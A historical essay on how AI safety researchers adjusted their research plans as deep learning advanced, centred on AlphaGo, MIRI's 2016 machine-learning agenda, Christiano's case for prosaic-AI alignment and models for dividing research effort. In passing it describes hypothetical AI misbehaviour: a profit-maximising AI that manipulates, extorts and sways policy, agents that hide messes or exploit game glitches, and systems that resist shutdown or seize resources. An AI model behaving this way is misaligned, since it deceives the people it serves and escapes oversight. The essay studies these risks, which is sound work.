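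In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for a 2019 newsletter, Gwern asks whether people like him were "wrong, or just unlucky". He could not remember any graph of neural networks' performance that should have convinced them. His suggested explanation is that when computers are slow and data is scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program. Neural networks, which must learn that knowledge, look worse and attract little money, so nobody finds the techniques that would make them work. This continues until hardware is so cheap that a poorly funded group can afford hundreds of failures, and progress then appears sudden.

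This plausibly explains why the evidence before about 2010 was so weak, but it has limits as a defence. Supporters of any failed method can say that it only needs a bigger computer, so nobody in 2005 could have used this argument to decide which method to back. It also does not excuse inattention after 2012, when the missing graphs began to appear. Gwern himself followed deep learning from AlexNet onwards and gradually came to see it as a possible path to general AI, mostly by reading papers.

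One LessWrong user goes much further, saying that reading large numbers of paper abstracts from 2015 and trying to guess which papers contained real improvements was enough to predict almost every later turning point, including AI that could hold a conversation. They say only stubbornness stopped others from doing the same. They also admit that in early 2016 they were overconfident about how fast progress would be. They expected too much too soon from attention, a technique that lets a network pick out the relevant parts of its input. But they underestimated AlphaGo and lost a bet on it.

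Forecasters normally make errors in both directions, but these errors weaken the claim that progress was easy to predict. The user deliberately kept most of their forecasts off the record, and apologised for making "strong unfalsifiable claims". They named people who might remember their arguments from 2016 and 2017, but another participant in the thread doubted that the field had been so predictable. Without dated forecasts, nobody can count how many were right or wrong, though the method itself was easy enough to try.

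A safety researcher who consulted the leading deep learning specialists would have found them divided over general AI. In his 2016 review, Shakirov described a range of predictions, with Andrew Ng very pessimistic, Hinton more moderate and Legg optimistic. Ng was pessimistic even though he had done as much as almost anyone to bring deep learning into industry.

Legg also gave advice that did not depend on his forecast being right. In a 2009 blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he criticised MIRI for "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that". He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. He was talking about building general AI, where funding more teams could also make the danger arrive sooner. The same advice carries less of that risk when applied to safety research, and a funder who thought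 Tenenbaum more likely to be right than Legg could still have followed it.

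## 2016: AlphaGo and the change in MIRI's research plans

On 27 January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. By May, MIRI had assigned half of its research team to the safety of machine learning systems, after years of working mainly on mathematics meant to apply to any kind of AI. A year later the new programme had largely stalled.

### The plan of 2014

MIRI was then following a plan from late 2014, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which gave four tests for choosing a research problem. The problem had to be concrete enough for immediate progress and neglected by other researchers. Solving it had to help make advanced AI safe, not just more capable. It also had to be a problem that people could not safely leave to future AI systems. A capable AI could be left to improve its own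 vision, for example, because good vision helps with almost any goal, but it could not be trusted to design the controls on its own behaviour if it had reasons to deceive its makers.

Four of the plan's six topics were about reliable reasoning, such as how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, or predict an agent more intelligent than itself. The other two were how to build systems that tolerate their programmers' mistakes and how a system could learn what to value.

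Soares and Fallenstein accepted that people would eventually have to do a great deal of work on real systems, but they thought it "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of it before anyone had a working design for AI smarter than people. Until then they wanted to understand problems that almost any such system would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what a practical chess program should approximate.

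This argument justified doing some theory better than it justified doing only theory. Soares and Fallenstein left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software works as intended, because many others were already studying it. But hardly anyone was studying the safety of neural networks in 2014. Researchers had also just found that tiny changes to a picture could fool AlexNet, which gave safety researchers a concrete problem to start on. MIRI could have replied that companies would fix such faults anyway to sell their products, and that no one else would study the problems MIRI had chosen.

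In 2015, a reader of an online forum for this kind of research learned that posts about the latest AI techniques were off topic, and challenged the plan. "The problem is that you think those are two separate things," the reader wrote of safety research and ordinary AI research. They suggested starting with the recommendation systems at Google and Facebook, which might be showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. Making such a system respect its makers' values would do some good at once, they argued, and the practical difficulties would guide the theory. They expected general AI in 10 to 15 years and thought pure theory would be useless until it was nearly complete.

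A graduate student in AI who was working for MIRI replied that Alan Turing had developed the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The student thought it best to solve the safety problem first for an imaginary computer of unlimited power, then scale the solution down. Critics answered that Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose computer a century before Turing, and that Konrad Zuse had built one for practical reasons, perhaps without knowing of Turing's work. The student thought general AI was fairly unlikely within 10 to 15 years, but agreed that partial solutions might be worth having by then, just in case. The student did not know a good way to produce them.

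That admission supports the reader's complaint, because experimenting on a small recommendation system was at least one way to look for partial solutions. But the reader had not foreseen the success of deep learning either. They expected the first superhuman AI to be a hodgepodge of special-purpose techniques and thought no single kind of algorithm would provide general intelligence. The case for working on practical systems did not depend on knowing which of them would succeed.

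### How AlphaGo worked

A Go player chooses among about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The same calculation for chess gives about 10¹²³. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules written by programmers, but nobody had found good scoring rules for Go. The best Go programs of 2015 instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing many quick simulated games to the end and counting the wins. These programs played as well as strong amateurs.

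*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind added neural networks to this search. One of them, the "policy network", proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from human games until it could predict the next move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. The network then played against past versions of itself, and training made it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the version trained only on human games.

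A "value network" estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share an outcome. DeepMind therefore had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on a single position from each.

During a game, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. At each step it picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gave the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 40 per cent and another 10 per cent. The first move's bonus starts four times as large. After seven tries, its P/(1 + N) has fallen to 0.40/8 = 0.05, half the untried move's 0.10, so AlphaGo tries the second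 move unless the first has had clearly better results. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. After the search, it plays the move it has explored most often.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

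Much of this strength came from the networks. Without search, the policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11 per cent. But the full system, which combined the value network with simulated games, won at least 95 per cent of its games against versions that lacked one or the other. Enthusiasts and sceptics of deep learning could therefore both find support in these results.

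Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years for such a victory. Independent evidence supports this claim, which DeepMind had an interest in making. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year, which suggested that they would beat the world champion in about a decade. Kierulf (2016), who develops Go software, recalled in *Google’s AlphaGo Beats Professional Go Player* having expected to wait at least five years and more likely ten. Kierulf had correctly predicted that tree search would be essential, but had also expected programs to need more methods specific to Go than they did.

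In the thread *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016) on a mailing list for Go programmers, Simon Lucas struggled to think of another mature and strongly contested AI problem where a new system had improved so much on its rivals. Another member recalled that someone on the list had tried, the previous February, training a network to predict winners. The idea was therefore available to other specialists, though few could have matched DeepMind's computers. The larger version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips.

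### Reactions from January to March

On the day of the announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before general AI, unlike Deep Blue's victory or robotic cars. He thought the result suggested that "human neural intelligence is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were touching on its foundations, but he did not conclude that deep learning in particular would lead to general AI.

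Yudkowsky reasoned that people learn Go largely by intuition, using a brain that can learn almost anything, and that chess-style programs had failed to copy this. Similar networks had learned to play dozens of old Atari video games without changes for each game. He thought researchers might therefore be starting to find methods that generalise as the brain does, and suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming.

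Yudkowsky added that he had already said in private conversation that a neural program doing far better at Go than the trend implied would be a warning sign. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is at least consistent with Bensinger's later statement that Yudkowsky had expected some other kind of AI to master Go. Given that expectation, a success for neural networks would have given him more reason to change his mind.

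A LessWrong reader replied in the thread *[Link] AlphaGo* that this argument proved too much, because when computers first won at draughts and chess, people could equally have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained. The reader thought AlphaGo had succeeded where neural networks were already strong. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and the program can practise as often as it likes. People can learn from a single example, from vague feedback and in changing situations, but the reader wrote that no neural network of the time could do these things without a great deal of engineering for each task.

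Another participant replied that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had mastered both vision and Go might soon master anything. The sceptic answered that a laptop uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games, but that does not make them the same problem. A third reader thought AlphaGo was no more informative about general AI than the 2012 ImageNet result, because both came from networks that learned patterns from large amounts of data.

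The participants also disagreed about how much data AlphaGo had needed compared with a human player. It had learned from 160,000 human games. One participant estimated that a professional might see 100,000 in a career, while another thought tens of thousands more likely. But AlphaGo had also played more than a million games against itself, more than any person could play.

The sceptics were right that the networks of 2016 had real limits. Their comparison with chess was less convincing, because Deep Blue's methods had not proved useful for recognising photographs or transcribing speech, as deep learning had. The breadth of deep learning's successes was better evidence than the victory at Go. Someone could accept all of this and still expect general AI to need several further ideas. In another discussion, a participant who thought general AI was far off said that AlphaGo should shift estimates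 "very little in a sooner direction".

Before the March match, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of deep learning, pointed out that Fan Hui was ranked only 633rd in the world. In a piece quoted in Afflictor's *The Go Journey Is Still Not Over*, he also asked what kind of system had won, since AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, an older method. AlphaGo's win over Lee in Seoul removed the doubt about Fan's ranking within weeks, but the question about the design remained. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus described how the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a top Go program by 14 games to 1, almost seven years after Lee's defeat. Pelrine's result showed that a superhuman program could still have serious weaknesses, but nobody deciding on research plans in 2016 could have known about that result.

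*Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016) used AlphaGo's match against Lee to illustrate how a superhuman system could look beatable until the end. Yudkowsky wrote most of it after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. After AlphaGo's strange loss in the fourth, he added a note that the loss had partly invalidated the article and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs". He said MIRI had not thought much about such flawed systems, which would matter only if general AI arrived with little or no ability to improve itself, and that "we're only just starting to turn our attention to those" cases. More than three years after AlexNet, MIRI had barely begun to study a future in which people trained AI systems that did not redesign themselves.

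In the thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, another LessWrong reader who had heard about the latest results from neural networks thought Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against them. The reader asked, "Should MIRI rethink its approach to friendliness?" ("Friendliness" was an early word for alignment.) Wei Dai, whose ideas had influenced MIRI's work on decision theory, asked what else MIRI could do. Critics have to answer that question, and two groups of researchers published answers within months.

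### From March to August

Around the time of the Lee Sedol match, Jessica Taylor of MIRI came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning. Some of her colleagues had recently concluded that general AI might arrive sooner than they had thought. After discussions with Yudkowsky, Soares, Paul Christiano and others, she drew up a list of problems.

In May, MIRI announced that Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on these problems for at least a year. They wanted to know what would happen if methods like those used in 2016 produced general AI, because recent progress suggested that fairly simple neural networks could be "very powerful and general".

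AlphaGo was probably one of several influences on this change. Taylor's later account does not mention it, and the May announcement refers to deep learning in general. In July, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues did cite AlphaGo in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, as one of four examples of recent progress. Another of the four was Tenenbaum's handwriting program, which came from an approach that competed with deep learning.

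The team planned to study AI that carries out limited tasks, such as finding a treatment for a disease, rather than AI that tries to improve the world in general. It listed eight problems.

| Problem | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting ambiguity | Ask a person when its training examples do not settle the answer | It has seen only house cats and dogs, and now meets a wild cat |
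| Informed oversight | Report what people need to know to judge its work | It writes a story and discloses any plagiarism |
| Imitating people | Do a complex task as a person would | It draws the kind of picture a person would draw |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid odd borderline cases | It makes normal burritos, not tiny ones that cost less |
| Goals in the real world | Achieve the result itself, not just the right sensor readings | It puts a strawberry in the room instead of fooling its camera |
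| Low impact | Avoid large side effects | It builds a house without tearing down others for materials |
| Mild optimisation | Stop once the result is good enough | It accepts a 99.9 per cent chance of making a sandwich |
| Averting harmful incentives | Not gather resources or resist shutdown just because this would help with its task | It lets people switch it off |

Taylor explained one of these in detail in a talk that summer, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. To detect ambiguity, a program can keep a set of candidate rules that all fit the examples it has seen. For a new picture, each rule gives a probability that the picture shows a cat. The program answers if these probabilities differ by no more than a small margin. Otherwise, it asks a person and uses the reply to narrow down the rules. The program must never give an answer that is wrong by more than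 the margin, and it must not ask too often.

Mathematicians can prove that this method will very probably succeed if the set of rules is small or simple enough and includes the correct one. Neither condition is realistic for a large network in a complicated world. Taylor therefore tried a weaker assumption, that the program's starting beliefs give every possibility at least 1/k of the probability it should have. If k is 100, a possibility that should have a probability of 10 per cent must get at least 0.1 per cent. The early results were promising, but this was still mathematics about learning systems, and the talk reported no experiments on actual networks.

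In June, between MIRI's announcement and its paper, six other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They included Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain, Christiano, and Jacob Steinhardt, who had argued with Yudkowsky about neural networks in 2013. Their running example was a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. If it was rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. It might experiment with a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behave badly in a building unlike the one it had trained in. It would also have to learn from people who could check only a little of its work.

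The two lists had much in common. Christiano had suggested many of the ideas behind MIRI's list, and Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had also discussed it with the team. The lists differed mainly in how the researchers meant to make progress. Amodei's group wanted to study practical problems by experimenting on current systems. According to *New paper*, MIRI's post about the July paper, agent foundations started with the least understood long-term problems, whereas *Concrete Problems* started with those most like problems in current systems. Taylor's agenda was somewhere between the two. MIRI regarded all three as useful.

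In her talk, Taylor assumed that future AI would probably still rely on something like deep learning and might arrive within a couple of decades. She was not confident of this, but thought the scenario deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. By this reasoning, MIRI could give deep learning half of its effort without believing that future AI would be based on it.

MIRI's strategy update of August 2016 shows how far its research plans had changed. MIRI named five people for the machine learning agenda, but it was also seeking researchers with strong mathematical intuitions and had an open position for a type theorist, a specialist in a branch of mathematical logic. The update does not mention a search for anyone experienced in training neural networks. MIRI hoped the new agenda would encourage machine learning researchers to work on alignment.

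That autumn, Soares told donors that MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers developed methods with a better theoretical basis than machine learning. He hoped the first general AI would come from such methods. In the discussion of his post, a commenter who agreed with him described Taylor's agenda as preparation for a less fortunate future, in which there was little time left and AI still resembled deep learning. MIRI was still betting on other methods, but it was now also preparing for the possibility that they would not come first.

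### What became of the new agenda

In 2017 Taylor explained, speaking only for herself, why she had stopped working on the agenda. She said progress had been slow. Her work on detecting ambiguity now looked like a dead end, though she was not highly confident of that. She and her colleagues understood many of the other problems slightly better than before, but still only vaguely, and they were not close to solving them.

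She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard. She had chosen them because they seemed important and possibly solvable, without any strong intuition about how to solve them. In agent foundations, researchers had begun with such intuitions and made more progress. In September 2016 MIRI announced its best-known result, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Taylor had spent part of that month helping with it.

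Her account also shows that MIRI did much less work on machine learning than its announcements implied. She officially led the programme but mostly did other things, including studying why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She thought this was largely the right decision because she expected the other work to be more valuable, but admitted that it had "made the official story somewhat misleading". The May announcement alone therefore doesn't prove that half of MIRI turned to deep learning.

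Taylor also wrote that she strongly preferred theory to experiments, and that the problems had not suited a purely theoretical approach. For some of them, nobody could say what a mathematical solution would look like. She came to believe that the central difficulties were philosophical, and that people would have to think about them differently before they could state the right problems.

Defenders of MIRI can take this as evidence that working on deep learning earlier would not have helped, because capable researchers tried it and made no progress. But those researchers tried to solve the problems with mathematics and hardly tested what experiments could achieve. Taylor's explanation fits both readings, though it counts against the idea that MIRI could have made great progress in 2013 simply by giving the same staff different problems. MIRI later moved much of its effort to new research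 that it kept private.

### What the evidence of 2016 supported

Deep learning's record was much stronger in spring 2016 than in 2012. Neural networks had matched the reported human error rate on ImageNet, learned to play Atari games from the screen and beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. But these successes all came in well-defined tasks with plenty of data or practice. No neural network could hold a sensible conversation on an arbitrary subject, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee could only play Go.

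Informed outsiders still mostly expected human-level AI to take decades. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, or by about 2061, and a 10 per cent chance within nine years. The wording of the question made a large difference. When asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of it happening within 122 years.

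Grace and colleagues published these results only in 2017, so we should not assume that researchers knew of them when making plans in early 2016. (Some MIRI staff may have seen the answers before publication, because Grace's project, AI Impacts, had ties to MIRI.) The survey does show what specialists believed at the time, and many of them agreed with safety researchers who expected general AI to take decades. But even a 10 per cent chance within nine years was too high to ignore, and the answers do not show how likely deep learning was to be the route.

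In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, commissioned academics to review some of MIRI's papers. It doubted that agent foundations would help with alignment and was not impressed by the results so far, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. One critic of MIRI bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next review would be no more favourable, and lost. The doubts of 2016 were therefore a reason to try other approaches as well, but they did not settle whether the mathematics would be useful.

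In 2012, a careful person could have defended a probability of 5 to 30 per cent that deep learning would be the main route to general AI. If the successes of the next three and a half years were twice as likely if deep learning was the main route as if it was not, they doubled the odds, raising 5 per cent to about 10 and 30 per cent to 46. The factor of two is a judgement, and people who know what happened later will be tempted to choose a larger one. A range of 10 to 50 per cent seems fair for the spring of 2016. Taylor thought this future deserved about as much attention as the most likely alternatives, which suggests that her estimate was near the top of that range.

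Safety researchers could also do more with the systems of 2016 than with AlexNet. A program that learns from rewards has a goal, at least in a simple sense, and its makers can get that goal wrong. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a program rewarded for its score in a video game might exploit a glitch instead of playing the game as its programmers intended. Researchers could produce such failures on a small scale and test remedies with far less hardware than AlphaGo used. Hubinger's defence, that theory was the best anyone could do without highly capable general-purpose models, is therefore weaker for 2016 than for 2012. It still has some force, because these programs could not understand instructions or deceive anyone deliberately.

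By the same calculation as for 2012, a year spent on deep learning now had to be worth between two and ten times as much as a year of agent foundations if deep learning turned out to be the route. With perhaps five people working on safety at the leading industrial laboratories, the next few could expect to make an unusually large difference. Assigning three of MIRI's researchers was reasonable across most of this range. Hiring one or two people who already trained neural networks would have been a better use of some of that effort and left more of the mathematicians free to do what they were good at.

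A good rule for when MIRI should move researchers to a new method would have required the method to succeed at several unrelated tasks with little redesign for each. Deep Blue would have failed this test in 1997, and Watson would probably have failed it in 2011, but deep learning passed it by early 2016 at the latest. Moving half the team after any famous victory would have been a worse rule, because it would have applied to Deep Blue and Watson as well. People could have stated the stricter rule without knowing what came next, and after a false alarm a few researchers would have lost a year or two.

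MIRI announced its new programme only about three months after DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui. But the advances in deep learning by the end of 2013, including a neural network that learned to play several Atari games, already justified one or two specialist posts. A specialist hired then would have had more than two years of experience with neural networks by the time MIRI needed someone to lead its new agenda.

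## Christiano's argument for acting before anyone knew

In November 2016, six months after MIRI assigned half of its research team to machine learning, Paul Christiano published an argument for going further. He was finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how programs learn from data. He argued that current methods should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He did not claim to know that these methods would lead to general AI, but he put the chance at more than 10 per cent and thought that was high enough to justify that focus.

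Christiano called this possibility prosaic AI, meaning general AI that involves no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Its developers would take something like the neural networks of 2016, give them far more computing power and data, and adjust the details until they worked. In 2026, Ngo wrote that deep learning had come much closer to general AI without any such idea, an outcome Christiano had treated as one of several possibilities.

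### From a 10 per cent chance to a research priority

Christiano knew of no convincing argument that prosaic AI was impossible. Over the previous 30 years, programs that learned from large amounts of data had done surprisingly well compared with programs that depended on understanding how to think. He also guessed that someone in 1990 who had to describe how general AI might work could easily have given the same group of methods a 10 to 20 per cent chance. That guess deserves less weight because he made it after AlphaGo, and Fischhoff's students overestimated what people without their knowledge would have thought. But his estimate for 2016 does not depend on that guess.

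His next premise was that nobody would know how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning trains a program to raise a score that a computer can calculate, and nobody could express human wishes as such a score. Christiano imagined a program that runs a business and learns to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper goods, but it might also manipulate people, extort money and influence government policy. The business's shareholders would benefit only while they controlled the program's hardware and rewards. Companies could agree to limit such programs, but any that broke the agreement would gain an advantage. Christiano thought people would probably cope, but that the chance of disaster was unreasonably high.

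A reader later objected that rewards shape a network's reasoning but don't necessarily become its goal, so well-chosen rewards might produce a system that carries out human wishes. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to choose such rewards.

Christiano argued that waiting would not supply the missing knowledge, because prosaic AI would by definition arrive without new insight into intelligence. Its developers would learn which network design worked best, and safety researchers could experiment on a real system, which might make them several times more efficient. In his view, though, a lack of such details was not holding alignment research back. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might become very capable with enough computing power, but nobody knew what code to write for the leading alignment proposals.

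Christiano also put a limit on what researchers could gain by waiting for the details. Suppose an alignment method for one network design is useless for every other, and the most likely design has a 40 per cent chance of being the right one. Someone who works on that design now has a 40 per cent chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design in advance would make the work at most 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as productive. The limit is low only if researchers can name a likely candidate. In 2016 they could, which made prosaic AI a better target for immediate work than a technology nobody had yet thought of.

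Christiano argued that safety work on current methods would not be entirely wasted if those methods fell short of general AI, because other kinds of general AI would probably reuse many of the same techniques. General AI was also more likely to be prosaic if it came early, since researchers would have had less time to find new ideas. He guessed that an hour of safety work was worth perhaps ten times as much if general AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then.

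Christiano also had an answer for MIRI researchers who thought nobody could align prosaic AI. To show that a problem has no solution, one has to rule out every possible approach, so he thought nobody should be confident yet that alignment was impossible. He also thought strong evidence of impossibility would be very useful, because it would mean that safety researchers could not catch up after someone built general AI, and it might persuade developers to coordinate or to build AI in some other way. If he was right, MIRI's pessimism about deep networks was a reason for somebody to study them.

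### What "nobody could know" leaves open

Defenders of the safety field say that the future of deep learning was unclear. Christiano agreed, and his argument starts from that uncertainty. Uncertainty is a good reply to critics who say researchers should have known deep learning would win. It does not justify leaving deep learning alone, because nobody knew that it would fail either. To justify that choice, a defender has to show that deep learning's chance of success was negligible, that nobody could have done useful work, or that enough people were already doing it.

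Christiano was still unsure in 2021 how soon AI would take over most jobs, after leading the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models. That year he told Daniel Filan, who interviews alignment researchers, that the chance was 5 to 10 per cent within ten years, about 25 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40. He also estimated that failure to align AI made humanity's future 10 to 20 per cent worse on average, which helps explain why modest probabilities were enough for him to act.

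His argument was weaker in 2012, because nobody could have looked at AlexNet, which labelled photographs, and said that a larger version might learn to run a business. In December 2013 a network learned to play Atari games by trial and error, which made that easier to imagine, and AlphaGo later made it much easier. So the premise that researchers had a definite target became stronger over the same years as the evidence for deep learning.

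Even if somebody should have worked on prosaic AI, it may not have deserved the largest share of effort. A 10 per cent chance would justify that share only if the work were unusually valuable, and Christiano supported that claim only with rough guesses.

### A model for dividing the effort

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how the size of the share depends on such guesses. Nobody in the safety field is known to have used it in 2016.

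Let p be the chance that general AI comes from current methods. Let a be the value of safety work on those methods if it does, and b the value of other safety work if it does not. The field puts a share x of its effort into safety work on current methods and the rest into other safety work. The model assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, and going from one researcher to two achieves as much as going from ten to twenty. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect roughly this pattern when people have very little idea how hard a problem is. The difficulty could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, and each doubling of effort covers an equal part of that range.

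The expected benefit is pa·ln(x) + (1 − p)b·ln(1 − x). Moving a little effort to current methods gains pa/x and costs (1 − p)b/(1 − x) for each unit moved. The best division is the one where these are equal:

x = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p is 0.3 and work on current methods would be twice as valuable as other work (a = 2, b = 1), the best share is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46 per cent. The table gives the best share for nine combinations.

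| Chance that current methods lead to general AI | a is half of b | a equals b | a is double b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% |

In a field of 30 people, these shares range from one or two people to 20. When the two kinds of work are equally valuable, the best share equals the probability p. Current methods deserve more than half of the effort only if a is more than nine times b at p = 0.1, or more than about 2.3 times b at p = 0.3. Christiano's factor of ten for early AI would be enough even at p = 0.1 if it applied in full, but it might not, because prosaic AI could also arrive late.

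The model assumes that other safety work is worthless if current methods win. MIRI would have objected to this, because it meant its mathematics to apply to any technology. If the other work is worth b either way, the formula becomes pa/(pa + b). With a equal to b, the best shares are 9 per cent, 23 per cent and 33 per cent, so MIRI's assumption makes little difference at low probabilities but a substantial one at p = 0.5.

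The assumption of logarithmic returns matters more. Cotton-Barratt warned that it was "doing quite a bit of work" in his models. If benefits instead grow with the square root of effort, the value of adding each extra person declines more slowly. With a equal to b, the best share then falls from 30 to 16 per cent at p = 0.3, and from 10 to about 1 per cent at p = 0.1. If each extra person added as much as the last, the whole field should work on whichever option had the higher expected value.

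Logarithmic returns also make the first few minutes of work on any problem infinitely valuable, which is absurd. The formula therefore never gives a share of zero, so it cannot be used to show that zero was wrong in 2012. That has to be shown with examples of useful work that somebody could have done.

### Moving with the evidence

New evidence changes p, and with it the best share. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence bears on p. A ratio of 3 means the evidence was three times as likely if current methods lead to general AI as if they do not. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. If p is 0.1, the odds are 1 to 9, and a ratio of 3 changes them to 3 to 9, which makes p 0.25. If a equals b, the best share of a field of 30 people rises from three to seven or eight.

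Another observation of the same strength would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.5 if it were independent of the earlier one. A new record on ImageNet a year after the last was hardly independent, because the same skill at recognising pictures explained both. A failure with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 would instead lower the probability from 0.1 to about 0.04, and the field could then return two of its three specialists to other work.

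People take longer to change fields than to change their minds. A mathematician needs a year or more to become good at training neural networks, and a university student who chooses the subject needs longer. Suppose each specialist can train one more every two years, so their number doubles. A field that starts with three specialists reaches seven or eight in a little over two and a half years. A field that starts with one needs almost six years, and a field with none has to find one first. These figures are again invented, but they show why hiring a few specialists early can be worth more than the research they do at first, because it shortens the delay if the evidence improves.

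### Reasons to wait

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had set out the case for patience in a 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project. His main reason was what he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less people know about its form and what would help. He imagined a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that another part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved hers anyway. Ord thought one could blame her for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck", though not for failing to foresee how things would turn out.

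Christiano thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later. Citing the Müller and Bostrom poll, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away.

Ord thought other kinds of work were better done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course soon. People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and an hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, though he was least certain about this, since examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and growing, and leaving most direct research for later. He allowed exceptions for research that would show whether a risk was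 real, earn academic respect or hold a movement together.

This is a serious argument against a large early programme of deep learning safety. It counts against agent foundations too, because that was also direct research on a distant problem. MIRI could reply that its mathematics would stay relevant whatever happened, but it had not finished that research and could only hope so. Ord's advice better supports a third option, learning about neural networks before trying to make them safe. Someone who could train networks in 2014 had a skill with many uses and could judge how quickly the technology was improving.

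A reader of the Global Priorities Project article doubted that a field could grow first and do research later. The reader wrote that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, and that only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. People also learn things from concrete work that they cannot learn from planning. On this view, even if the main goal was to recruit deep learning specialists, the field needed some deep learning research to show them.

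A year later, Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, extended Ord's analysis and put more weight on starting early. He compared safety work for a world where AI arrives within 20 years with work for one where it arrives in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone thought the later arrival much more likely. But if AI came soon, few people would have had time to work on the problem, so each extra year of effort would matter more.

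He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates and used the medians. They estimated that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that people could target the nearer problem 1.5 times as well, and that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

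Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts more work later and the growth continues until AI arrives. The larger amount of work that the later problem will receive then no longer reduces the value of working on it. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has had so far, and his colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had had three times as much. The result was 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

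He thought the truth lay between the two results. The estimates behind them came from five to eight people and varied widely. Combining the lowest figures for the first calculation gives about 0.1, and combining the highest gives about 150. The calculations therefore cannot show that early AI deserved priority, only that a scenario can be several times less likely than another and still deserve similar attention. Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for each scenario.

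He also noticed a social pressure that would lead people to neglect the possibility of early AI. "People hate being wrong and looking silly," he wrote. Even if 1 per cent was the right probability, when early AI failed to arrive the chance would usually seem in retrospect to have been almost zero, and someone who had spent 20 years preparing would appear to have wasted them. This is hindsight bias in the other direction. If deep learning had stalled in 2015, critics might now be accusing the safety field of chasing a fashion.

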